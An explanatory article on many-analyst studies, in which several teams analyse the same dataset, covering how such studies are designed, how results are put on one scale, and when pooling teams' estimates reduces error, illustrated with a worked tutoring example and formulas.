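# Crowdsourced data analysis: when pooling many analysts' results helps and when it does not

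## How a many-analyst study is run

In crowdsourced data analysis, organisers give several teams of analysts the same dataset and research question, have them work separately, and compare their answers. Researchers have run these many-analyst studies since the mid-2010s in psychology, neuroscience, economics, political science, epidemiology and ecology. The comparison shows how far a result depends on who did the analysis. Some organisers also pool the answers by averaging, taking the median, voting or weighting, hoping that the combined answer will be more reliable than any single team's. It is less clear how far pooling achieves this, since teams that work on the same data also inherit its faults.

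A case from surgery shows why researchers run many-analyst studies. Two articles in one journal used the same dataset to study whether putting the appendix in a retrieval bag during keyhole removal leads to fewer infections. One reported that the bag helped and the other that it did not. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, judged both analyses reasonable. The two research groups differed in which patients they included, how they measured the outcome and which other characteristics they adjusted for.

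The current method grew out of a correction. In 2013 the psychologists Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann published evidence that noble-sounding German surnames, such as König (king), help people's careers. Another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, asked for the data and found no such link with an approach that Silberzahn and Uhlmann came to accept as better, and the three wrote a joint commentary. In *Crowdsourced research*, in *Nature*, Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) then proposed that other teams should play devil's advocate before a finding is published, and described a first trial in which 29 teams studied red cards in football. A much older precedent dates from 1857, when the Royal Asiatic Society had four scholars separately translate the same unseen Assyrian inscription and took the close match between their versions as proof that scholars had deciphered the language.

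### What analysing a dataset involves

Analysts make a series of choices, called an analysis path, to get from a raw data file to a published number. They decide which cases to include (the sample), which recorded quantities represent the things being studied (the measures), which other characteristics to hold constant (the control variables), and what formula links them all (the statistical model).

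In an invented example, a town offers evening tutoring to 200 pupils and wants to know whether it raises marks in the summer exam, which is out of 100. Half of the pupils sign up, and 20 of those quit within two weeks. All 200 also sit a test in the autumn, six weeks after the tutoring begins.

| | Good autumn mark | Poor autumn mark |
|---|---|---|
| Did not sign up | 60 pupils, exam average 70 | 40 pupils, exam average 55 |
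| Signed up and stayed | 40 pupils, exam average 74 | 40 pupils, exam average 59 |
| Signed up and quit | none | 20 pupils, exam average 53 |

Ana compares everyone who signed up with everyone who did not, and finds that those who signed up averaged 0.2 points lower (63.8 against 64.0). Ben leaves out the quitters, who had almost no tutoring, and finds a gain of 2.5 points. Chloe keeps the quitters but compares pupils only with others in the same column of the table, because weaker pupils were more likely to sign up, and finds a gain of 3 points. Dev leaves out the quitters and compares within columns, and finds a gain of 4 points.

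All of them can defend their choices. Ana can argue that the town is paying to offer tutoring, and that some pupils will always quit. She can add that six weeks of tutoring may already have raised the autumn mark, so holding that mark constant would remove part of the effect the town is asking about. Ben and Dev can argue that pupils who had no tutoring can't show what it does. However, the pupils who stayed may also have been the keener ones.

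Each of the four answers is an effect size, a measure of how large a difference or an association is. Each also has sampling error, because these 200 pupils are one group among many that could have been in the data. The standard error is the typical size of that error. If marks within each cell of the table scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 7 points, Ana's standard error is about 1.5 points and Dev's about 1.1. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value 95 times in 100. Ana's runs from −3.1 to 2.7 and Dev's from 1.9 to 6.1. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant when the interval excludes zero, so Dev would report a significant gain and Ana would not, from the same 200 pupils. Neither interval accounts for the effect of the analyst's choices,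 because a standard error measures only sampling error.

The estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate, stated separately from the method. Ana and Ben have different estimands, since Ana wants the effect of signing up and Ben wants the effect of tutoring on pupils who stick with it. Ana and Chloe have the same estimand but disagree about how to estimate it. Pooling Ana's and Chloe's answers by averaging them might therefore give a result closer to the truth than either, but an average of Ana's and Ben's would estimate neither of the effects they want to know.

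When the outcome is yes or no, such as passing the exam, analysts often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 90% of tutored pupils and 80% of the others pass, their odds of passing are 9 and 4, so the odds ratio is 9/4, or 2.25. A ratio of 1 means there is no difference between the groups.

### The steps of the design

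The most complete instructions for organisers are the 2021 guidance by Aczel and colleagues. Four researchers drafted it after reviewing the earlier projects they knew of, then invited 81 experts, including the organisers of those projects, to revise it. Fifty took part, and 48 rated the final list of ten practices. Each practice received a median rating of at least 8 on a nine-point scale in the first round. Aczel and colleagues suggest that the panel agreed so readily partly because it had already edited the draft. The ratings show that experienced organisers work in similar ways, but the panel did not test whether studies that follow the list come closer to the truth.

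Organisers begin with the question and the data. They supply a codebook that explains every variable, and they keep their own expectations and preferred methods to themselves. They face a trade-off in how sharply to word the question. "Is happiness age-dependent?" lets teams decide what counts as happy, which shows how differently researchers read it, while "Are young people more happy than old ones?" narrows the readings and makes the answers easier to compare. The method suits complex data and disputed topics best, as Christensen noted in *Many Analysts, One Dataset*, a short description of the football trial. Silberzahn and Uhlmann expected little from a crowd when the data and design are simple. Where privacy rules forbid sharing the data, organisers can hand out simulated data, collect the teams' code and run it on the real records themselves.

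The organisers next recruit analysts. One extra analyst may be enough to show that a conclusion is fragile, as the appendix articles did by accident. Estimating how widely results vary takes many more, for the same reason that a survey needs many respondents. Volunteers are easier to find than to keep. The football trial had no budget and attracted its analysts with two tweets and a Facebook post. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), a much larger project that organised fresh analyses of 100 published studies, drew 1,141 sign-ups. Of these, 459 delivered an analysis in time, mostly for a fee of 100 dollars each. Analysts who volunteer and finish are not a random sample of their profession.

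Pooling depends more on the teams' independence than on anything else in the design, because teams that confer may all make the same mistake. The 2021 panel's rule is that teams do not discuss their analyses until all have submitted a first report. Colleagues from the same laboratory may enter separately if they follow this rule, and an organiser who answers one team's question should send the answer to every team. Full independence is hard to get when the question comes from a published study. In the 2026 project, the organisers let analysts read the original article because blacking out its methods would often have removed the theory as well. They accepted that the original analysis might then anchor the new ones.

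Organisers usually promise co-authorship, which must not depend on what a team finds. A lone team may struggle to publish a null result, but Silberzahn and Uhlmann argued that in a crowd it counts as much as any other result, which removes one reason to look for a striking number. The 2026 project made authorship conditional on finishing on time, passing an evaluation by peers and approving the manuscript. The organisers conceded that analysts who know the published answer may still be tempted to produce a different one to have something new to say.

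Many studies then collect analysis plans before the teams see results, so that nobody can try several methods and keep the one whose result they like best. The panel advises requiring plans from every team or from none. It also recommends that organisers register their own plan for processing the answers, since organisers, like analysts, could otherwise choose the method that gives the result they prefer. If the aim is to watch how choices develop while people work, a fixed plan defeats the purpose. Organisers can instead guard against bias by giving out disguised data or only part of the real data.

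Each team then submits its code, an estimate, a conclusion in words, and an explanation of how the conclusion follows from the estimate. Estimates and conclusions do not always come from the same analysis, and the 2026 project collected them in separate tasks. In the first, analysts could run as many analyses as they liked but had to draw a single conclusion about the claim. In the second, they produced one statistical result, following instructions on matters such as exclusions so that it would be comparable with one particular result in the original article. With a single task, the organisers would have had either several numbers per analyst and no rule for choosing among them, or one number too narrow to support the analyst's conclusion.

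The lead team, or someone it appoints, then reruns each team's code to see whether it reproduces the submitted numbers. The lead team may exclude an analysis with a major error, provided that it gives the reason and publishes the excluded result in a supplement. Peers rate the soundness of the methods, which a rerun cannot test. In the football trial, analysts rated anonymised descriptions of each method without seeing its results. Evaluators in the 2026 project did see the results, which helped them spot gross errors but also meant that they could rate a method more favourably because they liked its answer. They worked from descriptions and did not check the code line by line.

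Some studies end with rounds of discussion, in which teams read each other's methods, revise their analyses, and debate what the results mean. This can catch mistakes, but it can also lead a junior analyst to abandon a sound analysis after seeing that a senior one did something else. The panel therefore suggests showing methods first, without names or results. The teams' results are also no longer independent after discussion, so an organiser who wants to know what separate teams would have found has to keep the original submissions.

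The panel did not settle how many analysts to recruit, who should qualify, how to judge whether an analysis is valid, or how to measure robustness. In 2021 its members knew of no method for deriving a single answer that accounted for every uncertain choice.

### Putting results on one scale

Teams report results in whatever units their models produce, so organisers must put them on the same scale before comparing or averaging them. A common choice is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The division removes the original units, but the result depends on which standard deviation the analyst uses. Dev's 4 points come to about 0.4 if he divides by the spread of marks across all his pupils, and to about 0.6 if he divides by the spread within the cells of the table. In the 2026 project, Aczel and colleagues could compare only 396 of the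 504 analyses with the original on this scale, because some articles lacked the necessary figures and some models, such as logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes), gave statistics that they could not convert to *d*.

Conversion can make identical effects look very different, as van Assen, Stoevenbelt and van Aert (2022) showed with a constructed example in *The end justifies all means*. The paper criticises a project in which 120 teams studied religion and well-being, and whose organisers converted results to standardised regression coefficients. Such a coefficient is the slope of the line relating outcome to cause, multiplied by the standard deviation of the cause and divided by that of the outcome. Van Assen and colleagues built four datasets, each made up of six groups. Within every group, the outcome rises by exactly 1 when the cause rises by 1. They then moved whole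 groups up or down on one or both variables, which changes the overall standard deviations but not the slope within groups. The standardised coefficients were 0.632, 0.095, 6.628 and 0.992. An organiser who saw only these numbers would report large disagreement, even though the effect within groups is the same in all four datasets. More than a third of the teams in the religion project had used models for grouped data of this kind.

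They advise comparing only the sign of each estimate and the strength of the evidence for or against an effect, because these need no conversion. This is safe and enough for a vote, but it leaves out the size of the effect, which is often what a patient or a minister wants to know.

Odds ratios have a different weakness, which *A formal framework for generalized reporting methods in parametric settings* (Kümpel and Hoffmann, 2022) illustrates with the football data. A ratio of 1.3 looks substantial on a chart with a line drawn at 1. If the event happens half the time, that ratio means a rise from 50% to about 57%. But if the event is rare, as red cards are, the absolute change is much smaller. For an event that happens 4 times in 1,000, the same ratio means a rise to about 5.2 in 1,000. Kümpel and Hoffmann also noticed that the requested scale had shaped the analysis, because teams listed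 as using linear models, which do not yield odds ratios, had fitted a second, logistic model just to supply the figure the organisers wanted.

Their alternative is the generalised marginal effect, which is calculated from a model's predictions. Suppose a team has fitted a logistic model of passing the exam. For every pupil, the team predicts the chance of passing twice, once as if tutored and once as if not, then subtracts and averages the differences over all pupils. The result is in percentage points, whatever kind of model the team used. For a numerical cause, such as hours of tutoring, the team averages the slope of the prediction instead. If every value from *a* to *b* hours is weighted equally, this average slope is the average prediction at *b* minus the average prediction at *a*, divided by *b* − *a*. Kümpel and Hoffmann fitted three kinds of model to the football data (linear, Poisson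 for counts, and logistic) and could plot the results of all three on one chart, as expected red cards per game.

Averaging also requires deciding whom to average over. In a hospital example, predicting outcomes for all patients as if each belonged first to one ethnic group and then to another gave quite different numbers from comparing the patients who actually belonged to each group. The method covers regression models with a fixed set of unknown parameters and has not yet been extended to survival models, which are common in medicine. Organisers also have to ask for the right model output in advance. Aczel and colleagues had not done this, so in 2026 they could compute these effects for only a sample of their studies. Results in the same unit can still have different estimands, as with Ana's and Ben's, which are both in exam points but estimate different things.

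### What a single number leaves out

Organisers can also ask teams whether they believe their own estimates, since the estimates alone don't show this. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* (Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire for this purpose, developed with 37 experts. Teams complete it after submitting their conclusions and before they see anyone else's. Eight items concern the evidence, including whether the effect now seems plausible, held across the team's own checks, differed between subgroups, and is large enough to matter in practice. The other ten concern the study itself, including its sample, its measures and any missing variables. Each item has four possible answers plus "not applicable", with no midpoint for undecided teams to choose. Sarafoglou and colleagues also advise asking teams, before they see the data, how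 plausible the hypothesis seems, so that organisers can check whether prior beliefs are related to results.

They tested a near-final version of the tool on teams from the religion project, where all but three of the 120 had reported a clearly positive link. The replies raised some doubts that the estimates had not shown. Teams that had looked at subgroups were comparatively sceptical that the link held across them, and some were concerned that the questions might not measure religiosity the same way in every country. Only 42 teams answered, about a year after finishing their analyses, so this is more a demonstration of the tool than a finding about religion.

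### One team, every path

In a multiverse analysis, a single team examines the same problem by listing the defensible options at each step, running every combination and reporting all the results. The tutoring example has four combinations, which one person could run in an afternoon. The analysis that introduced the name, by Steegen and colleagues in 2016, had between 120 and 210 combinations per outcome. Multiverses have since grown to thousands or even billions of models, according to Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*

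A multiverse analysis costs less than a many-analyst study, can be run on data that cannot be shared, and covers combinations of choices that no volunteer tried. Unlike a many-analyst study, it cannot show how many competent analysts would choose each method, because how often a method appears depends on how many combinations include it. Readers still tend to treat the most common result as the most likely, which Rohrer and colleagues warn against. The options also come from a single team. Rohrer and colleagues cite two multiverse analyses of the same surveys on teenagers and digital technology. One team concluded that any link with well-being was small, while the other, looking at girls and social media in particular, concluded that it was substantial and negative.

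Both designs run into trouble when the paths have different estimands. In *Many analyses*, the statistician Tim Morris sets three conditions for a useful alternative analysis: it must target the same estimand, it must be capable of giving a different answer, and there must be real doubt about which answer to back if the two disagree. He points out that many-analyst studies need not meet the first or the last. Rohrer and colleagues take the milder view that different readings of a question are worth discovering if the aim is to document what researchers do. Such differences are a defect for anyone who wants to pool the answers. The two designs can also be used together, with the crowd supplying the options and the organisers then running every workable combination.

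### Measuring the spread

The easiest way to describe disagreement between teams is to give the highest and lowest results. It is a poor measure, because the gap between them grows with the number of teams even when the teams are no more at odds. Suppose that results follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. SAS's *D2 Function*, a page of statistical software documentation, has the formula for the average gap among *n* results:

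σ × ∫ [1 − Φ(x)ⁿ − (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ] dx

Here Φ(x) is the probability that one result falls below x. The bracket is then the probability that x lies between the lowest and highest results, and integrating it over all x gives the average distance between them. O'Reilly's *Table of Control Chart Constants* lists this distance as 1.1 standard deviations for 2 results, 2.3 for 5 and 3.1 for 10. For 30 results, the formula gives 4.1.

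If teams' estimates vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates will average about 0.23 in a study with 5 teams and about 0.41 in one with 30. The second field would look nearly twice as divided, even though the teams' estimates vary equally in both. The gap also depends on only two teams, so one coding error can determine it. The standard deviation across teams does not grow with the number of teams, though with five teams it is a rough estimate. The part of it that comes from the teams' choices rather than from sampling is the between-analyst spread, written τ. If a study reports only its highest and lowest results, dividing the gap by the factor for its number of teams (about 2.3 for 5 teams and 4.1 for 30) gives an approximate standard deviation, as long as the results are close to normal and neither extreme is an outlier.

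## What averaging analyses can and cannot remove

Suppose the organisers of the tutoring study fix the estimand, so that every team estimates the effect of signing up, and then average the teams' answers. The average can still be wrong for three reasons. If keener pupils signed up and nobody recorded keenness, no team can adjust for it, and every answer is off in the same direction. This is shared error, and its average over teams is b. The 200 pupils, who are the same for every team, may also be an unlucky draw. This is sampling error. Finally, teams make different choices, such as whether to compare pupils with similar autumn marks, as Chloe does and Ana does not. These choices produce the between-analyst spread, τ.

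### The error of an average

Write θ for the true effect. Team k's estimate is then

y_k = θ + b + e + a_k

Here e is the sampling error, with typical size se, and a_k is the team's own deviation, with typical size τ. The deviations average zero over all the teams that might have taken part, because b includes any deviation they share. Averaging the estimates of K teams leaves θ, b and e unchanged, since they are the same in every estimate, and replaces a_k with the mean of the K deviations. The error of the average is therefore b + e + (mean deviation).

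Squaring this gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average zero as long as the luck of the draw has nothing to do with the teams' deviations. The mean of K independent deviations has a variance of τ²/K, so the expected squared error of the average is

b² + se² + τ²/K

Only the last part shrinks as more teams join. Machine-learning researchers use a more general version of this formula when they combine the predictions of K models. *DICE* (2021), a paper on groups of neural networks, describes Ueda and Nakano's 1996 result that the expected squared error equals the squared average bias, plus the average variance divided by K, plus the average covariance times (1 − 1/K). In a many-analyst study, each team's variance is se² + τ², and the covariance between two teams is se² because they share the draw. Substituting these gives the formula above.

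*Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) includes an example with se = 0.15 and τ = 0.10. If the unit is Cohen's *d*, 0.15 is roughly the standard error for two groups of 100 pupils. The table gives the square root of the expected squared error, with b set to zero, and its last column shows the figure that standard meta-analysis would report.

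| Teams | Uncertainty if τ = 0.10 | Uncertainty if τ = 0.30 | Standard meta-analysis, τ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.335 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.090 |
| 25 | 0.151 | 0.162 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.018 |

With τ = 0.10, no number of teams brings the uncertainty below 0.15, and going from 4 teams to 25 helps about as much as adding 10% more pupils. That matters because, as *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2024) points out, many-analyst studies use a lot of resources. With τ = 0.30, pooling helps far more, and 25 teams cut the uncertainty in half. Shared error can cancel the gain. If b is 0.10 and τ is 0.10, the uncertainty with 25 teams is 0.181, about the same as with one team and no shared error.

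Real spreads seem to be closer to the larger figure, or above it. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, found three many-analyst papers in the social sciences, covering five hypotheses, that had the numbers needed for a comparison. Their measure, H = √(se² + τ²)/se, is how many times larger a standard error becomes when it includes the effect of analysts' choices. H is 1.2 in the example with τ = 0.10 and 2.2 with τ = 0.30. The five real values ran from 1.72 to 12.69, with a median of 4.08. The highest, from the football data, fell to 2.72 once they removed two teams with unusually small standard errors. They add that vague questions may have inflated the spread. If so, part of it comes from teams estimating different things.

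### Counting the data once

Standard meta-analysis gives a standard error of 0.036 for 25 teams. For equally precise results, its formula is √((se² + τ²)/K), which divides both the sampling variance (se²) and the variance between teams (τ²) by K. This is correct when 25 studies each recruit their own participants, because their sampling errors tend to cancel out. But 25 teams analysing the same 200 pupils share the same sampling error, and the formula treats them as if they had 5,000 pupils. If the average effect were 0.10, the organisers would report a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.17 and declare the effect significant. The correct interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.40. According to Bartoš and colleagues, the organisers of two many-analyst studies, one in ecology and one on speech, pooled their results with the standard method.

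Single-dataset meta-analysis, the alternative from Bartoš and colleagues, changes how much each team's result counts. The likelihood of a result is a function that gives the probability of that result for each possible value of the true effect. Standard meta-analysis multiplies the teams' likelihoods together. If 25 teams all run the identical analysis, this raises one likelihood to the 25th power, as if the same data had arrived 25 times. Single-dataset meta-analysis first raises each likelihood to the power of its team's weight, with the weights summing to one. With equal weights of 1/25, the product of the 25 identical likelihoods is the original likelihood, so the pooled answer is exactly as uncertain as one team's.

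The organiser divides each squared standard error by the team's weight and then runs ordinary meta-analysis software. With 25 equally weighted teams, this turns a standard error of 0.15 into 0.75. Averaging 25 independent results with that standard error gives a standard error of 0.75/√25, which is 0.15 again.

The spread, τ, needs separate treatment because each new team does add information about how much analysts differ. The organiser therefore first estimates τ using the original standard errors and a random-effects model, the form of meta-analysis that allows the true effect to vary between results. The organiser then fixes τ at that value and estimates the average with the enlarged standard errors. The variance of the average is (K × se² + τ²)/K = se² + τ²/K, which is the error formula without b.

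Bartoš and colleagues tested the method on simulated studies, each with 100 observations and between 3 and 300 analyses, and ran each setting 10,000 times. Its standard error stayed close to the actual scatter of the pooled estimates, though it was slightly too small when the teams' choices differed. With standard meta-analysis, adding teams shrank the stated standard error and raised the false positive rate. The two methods gave almost identical pooled estimates, so the correction mainly changes the stated uncertainty. The simulated teams' estimates were centred on the true value, so the simulations did not test what happens when teams share an error.

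Standard meta-analysis and the single-dataset method differ most when many analyses can be run with little effort. Bartoš and colleagues pooled 1,667 analysis paths from Orben and Przybylski's multiverse analysis of teenagers' technology use and well-being. Standard meta-analysis gave a standardised coefficient between −0.011 and −0.009, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a tiny negative link. The single-dataset method gave −0.03 to 0.01, which is compatible with no link.

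The method treats the teams' data as overlapping completely. This is rarely exactly true, because teams drop different cases and choose different measures, so some of their sampling error differs and would average out. The real overlap is hard to work out, and Bartoš and colleagues chose the assumption that gives the largest standard error.

The first stage can underestimate the spread among teams because they all analyze the same data. A random-effects model assumes that results differ somewhat through sampling alone and counts only the excess as spread, but teams with the same data have no such sampling differences. If the standard error is 0.15 and the true spread (τ) is 0.10, the teams' estimates have a variance of 0.01. The model attributes up to 0.0225 to sampling, so it would return a spread of zero. With a τ of 0.30, it would return about 0.26. Holzmeister and colleagues treat such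 figures as lower bounds, whereas Bartoš and colleagues think the standard model may still give a valid spread. A reported spread of zero, such as the one in their reanalysis of data on marriage and heart disease, does not show that the analysts' choices made no difference. The problem has little effect on the pooled average when there are many teams, because the formula divides τ² by the number of teams, K.

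The average gives more weight to teams with small standard errors. A standard error may be small because the team used the data efficiently, or because it wrongly treated repeated observations of the same person as unrelated. Bartoš and colleagues note that several teams in the football study ignored groupings of this kind.

Holzmeister and colleagues suggest two other ways to test a pooled result. The simpler is to average the teams' z-values (each estimate divided by its standard error), which ignores the spread but is reasonable when there are many teams. The other is to repeatedly resample both the data and the list of analysis paths and see how much the average changes. Resampling would capture both kinds of uncertainty, but the organisers would have to rerun every team's code many times, whereas single-dataset meta-analysis needs only the estimates and standard errors.

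### The crowd against its members

An identity in simple algebra lies behind many claims for the wisdom of crowds:

(average − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − average)²

The squared error of a crowd's average estimate equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. The social scientist Scott Page called this the diversity prediction theorem. In machine learning it is called the ambiguity decomposition, which *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits to Krogh and Vedelsby (1995). It holds for any set of estimates, whether or not people made them independently.

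Suppose the truth is 10 and three teams estimate 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their estimates average 11 and have a variance of 6. The squared error of the average estimate is the mean squared error minus the variance, 7 − 6 = 1, so the average does as well as the best team and better than the other two. If the teams instead estimate 10, 12 and 14, the average is 12, with a squared error of 4. This is still below the teams' mean squared error of 6.7, as it must be, but it is worse than the first team's estimate, which is exactly right.

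The identity therefore guarantees only that the average's squared error is no larger than the average squared error of its members. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), which tested such theories on forecasts by professional economists, points out that this doesn't mean the crowd beats most of its members. A later paper on the same survey, *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), compared two ways of combining the forecasts. Both missed by about 20% on average, versus 15% for the winners of each forecasting contest and 31% for a standard statistical algorithm. Nobody could have known the winners in advance, so 20% is a respectable result.

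A more varied crowd does not necessarily make a smaller error, even though the identity subtracts the variance, because changing an estimate to add variance usually changes the members' average error too. If the third team's estimate moves from 14 to 20, the variance of the three estimates, now 10, 12 and 20, becomes seven times as large, and the crowd's squared error rises from 4 to 16. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this criticism of Page's arguments, with an example in which variety a little more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold.

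When teams analyze the same dataset, their individual squared errors average b² + se² + τ², and the variance of their estimates averages τ²(1 − 1/K). Subtracting the second from the first gives the squared error of the pooled estimate again, b² + se² + τ²/K. The subtracted term depends only on how much the teams disagree, so it cannot offset an error that all the teams make.

Choosing the best team's result instead of averaging requires knowing which team is best. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) compared weighted averages with a single member chosen by various rules, allowing for members who are biased or correlated. A weighted average was almost always the better choice unless one could identify the best member with certainty. The paper also reanalysed a sports-betting experiment in which the participants were systematically biased. The crowd was not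 particularly accurate, but it still did better than its individual members. An average of many analysts' results can likewise be inaccurate even when it is better than the individual teams' results, and one cannot tell this from those results alone.

### How many independent analyses a crowd is worth

Another way to express the limit is to ask how many fully independent analyses would be as informative as the K that the organisers have. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this for experts whose errors are correlated. If every expert's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of K experts has an error variance of σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. The average of n independent experts has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

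n = K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Twenty teams whose results are correlated at ρ = 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent analyses. Adding more teams raises this number toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is 2 here, so even a thousand teams count as fewer than two.

In a many-analyst study, the shared sample alone produces a correlation of se²/(se² + τ²) between teams' results. With se = 0.15 and τ = 0.10, the correlation is 0.69, and 25 teams are equivalent to 1.4 analyses of separate datasets. With τ = 0.30, the correlation falls to 0.2, and the 25 teams are equivalent to 4.3 separate analyses. The average is still less accurate in the second case, with an uncertainty of 0.162 against 0.151. The equivalent number is higher because the individual analyses are less accurate, which leaves more error for averaging to remove. Habits that teams share raise the correlation further, but organisers who already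 include them in b should not count them again in ρ.

Experts often agree closely. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations between experts' judgements of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They conclude that consulting many experts often brings little. Putting these figures straight into the formula overstates the problem, because they compare judgements, and two forecasters who are both right will also agree. The formula requires the correlation between errors, which one can calculate only after learning the true answers for many cases.

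In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts agree more when the pieces of information available to them are correlated and when they weight them similarly, and agree less when their judgements contain more random noise. Broomell and Budescu also describe a 1978 result by Hogarth, that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can help the group more than adding the most accurate expert available. This gives organisers a reason to recruit analysts from different disciplines and statistical traditions, as long as those analysts understand the data.

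### Mean, median, weights and votes

Organisers have to choose how to combine the answers. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that the mean is the more relevant summary if all the analysis paths are equally legitimate, and that the median is more robust to outliers. If the team that estimated 14 had typed 140 by mistake, the mean of 8, 11 and 140 would be 53, while the median would still be 11. Using the median adds little uncertainty. When the teams' deviations follow a bell curve, the median of many estimates has about 1.57 times the variance of their mean, but this factor applies only to the τ²/K part of the total variance. With τ = 0.30 and 25 teams, using the median raises the uncertainty from 0.162 to about 0.168.

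The mean and the median also respond differently to a shared mistake. If four of ten teams make the same mistake and the other six are exactly right, the median is right but the mean is off by four tenths of the error. If six teams make it, the mean is off by six tenths of the error and the median by all of it.

Single-dataset meta-analysis allows teams to be weighted by the quality of their work, but the gain is small if weaker teams are merely more erratic. Suppose the sampling standard error is 0.15, and the estimates of ten careful teams have a standard deviation of 0.10 and those of ten careless teams 0.30. A plain average of all 20 has an uncertainty of 0.158, and the best possible weights reduce it to 0.153. The gain is larger if the careless teams also share an error. If that error raises all their estimates by 0.20, the plain average has an uncertainty of 0.187, and leaving those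 teams out reduces it to 0.153.

To leave careless teams out of the average, the organiser must know which teams are careless. In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, a study of people estimating correlations, averaging only the estimates of the individually best assessors improved accuracy the most, but in that task researchers could score each person against the right answer. The study also found that adding people improved accuracy much more than having one person use several methods, which gives some support to using a crowd instead of a single team's multiverse.

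Organisers of many-analyst studies usually have only peer ratings to judge teams by, and the evidence on these ratings is mixed. In the football study, teams whose methods inspired more confidence in their peers had more similar results, according to research that Kowall and colleagues (2025) cite in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*. But in the ecology study, Gould and colleagues found no strong relationship between the ratings and a result's distance from the pooled mean. Neither study had a known correct answer to check against, and closeness to the other teams is a sign of quality only if those teams are right. *Modeling Expertise in Group Decisions* reports that perceived and actual expertise often differ, and that a plain average is surprisingly reliable compared with deferring to whoever seems most competent.

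The remaining common rule is a vote, in which organisers count how many teams found a statistically significant effect. A vote is the only option when teams report just a yes or a no, as in the study of brain scans discussed below, but it is a poor measure of whether an effect exists. If the true effect is exactly two standard errors, estimates from repeated samples scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about 52% of them exceed 1.96, the usual threshold for significance.

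The detection rate depends heavily on how much data there is. With a quarter of the pupils, the same effect would be one standard error, and a test would detect it 17% of the time. With four times the original number of pupils, it would be four standard errors, and a test would detect it 98% of the time. An organiser who reported either percentage as the share of teams that found an effect would mostly be describing the size of the dataset.

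In a many-analyst study the vote is also unstable, because all the teams analyze the same sample. Suppose the true effect is 0.30, with se = 0.15 and τ = 0.10. In a typical sample, about 52% of teams will find a significant effect. If sampling error lowers every estimate by one standard error, the share falls to about 7%, and if it raises them by one, the share is 94%. Adding teams makes the percentage more precise but does not correct for the sampling error they share. In very large datasets, even a small shared error will exceed two standard errors, and the teams may vote unanimously for an effect that does not exist.

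### What an average over volunteers means

Even a correctly calculated average may not answer a clear question. Morris considers what its weights represent. An ideal average would give less weight to defensible analyses that rest on stronger or less plausible assumptions. Since nobody will agree on how much less, one could instead weight each analysis by the probability that a qualified researcher would choose it. A many-analyst study approximates these probabilities by counting how many teams choose each analysis. Morris thinks the approximation is coarse, because ten yes-or-no decisions make 1,024 possible paths and a study will have tens of teams at best. The teams also differ in expertise, and people run these studies partly because they don't believe every passable analysis is equally good. The organisers have also already decided how to design the study and collect the data, and those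 decisions may matter more than anything the analysts do.

Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, argue that these studies are valuable for what they reveal about current practice, not as answers to the research questions. In their view, the skill analysts most often lack is stating an estimand precisely and finding a model that identifies it, and this problem is as common in ordinary published research as in these studies.

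Holzmeister and colleagues defend pooling on the grounds that a normal paper reports one analysis path chosen by one team, and they see no apparent reason to care more about that path than about the whole range of equally justifiable ones. They describe a many-analyst study as a multiverse analysis weighted by how often real analysts make each choice. Bartoš and colleagues likewise assume that the analyses are a representative sample of the plausible ones. They find this easier to believe of a crowd than of a multiverse, which may include many paths that no sensible analyst would take.

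The small number of teams matters less if the organisers want only an average. Twenty-five teams cannot cover 1,024 paths, but they can estimate the mean result of the population they come from with an error of about τ/5, just as a poll can estimate average income without interviewing people in every occupation. If volunteers differ from other researchers, however, their average would be a good estimate of what volunteers find, and recruiting more of them would not remove the difference from the rest of the profession.

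The crowd-error identity implies that, even if the volunteers are not a representative sample, the squared error of their average is no larger than the expected squared error of a volunteer picked at random. This is a good reason to prefer the average to the result of whichever team happened to publish first, but a weaker reason to prefer it to the work of a specialist who has thought hard about the estimand.

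None of these replies covers teams that estimate different quantities. Bartoš and colleagues restrict their method to teams with a common estimand, and advise organisers to word the question precisely enough that all teams estimate the same thing. They suggest that serious violations of this requirement may appear as separate clusters of results. The absence of clusters is only weak evidence of a common estimand, because different estimands can have similar values, or there can be so many that the results blur together.

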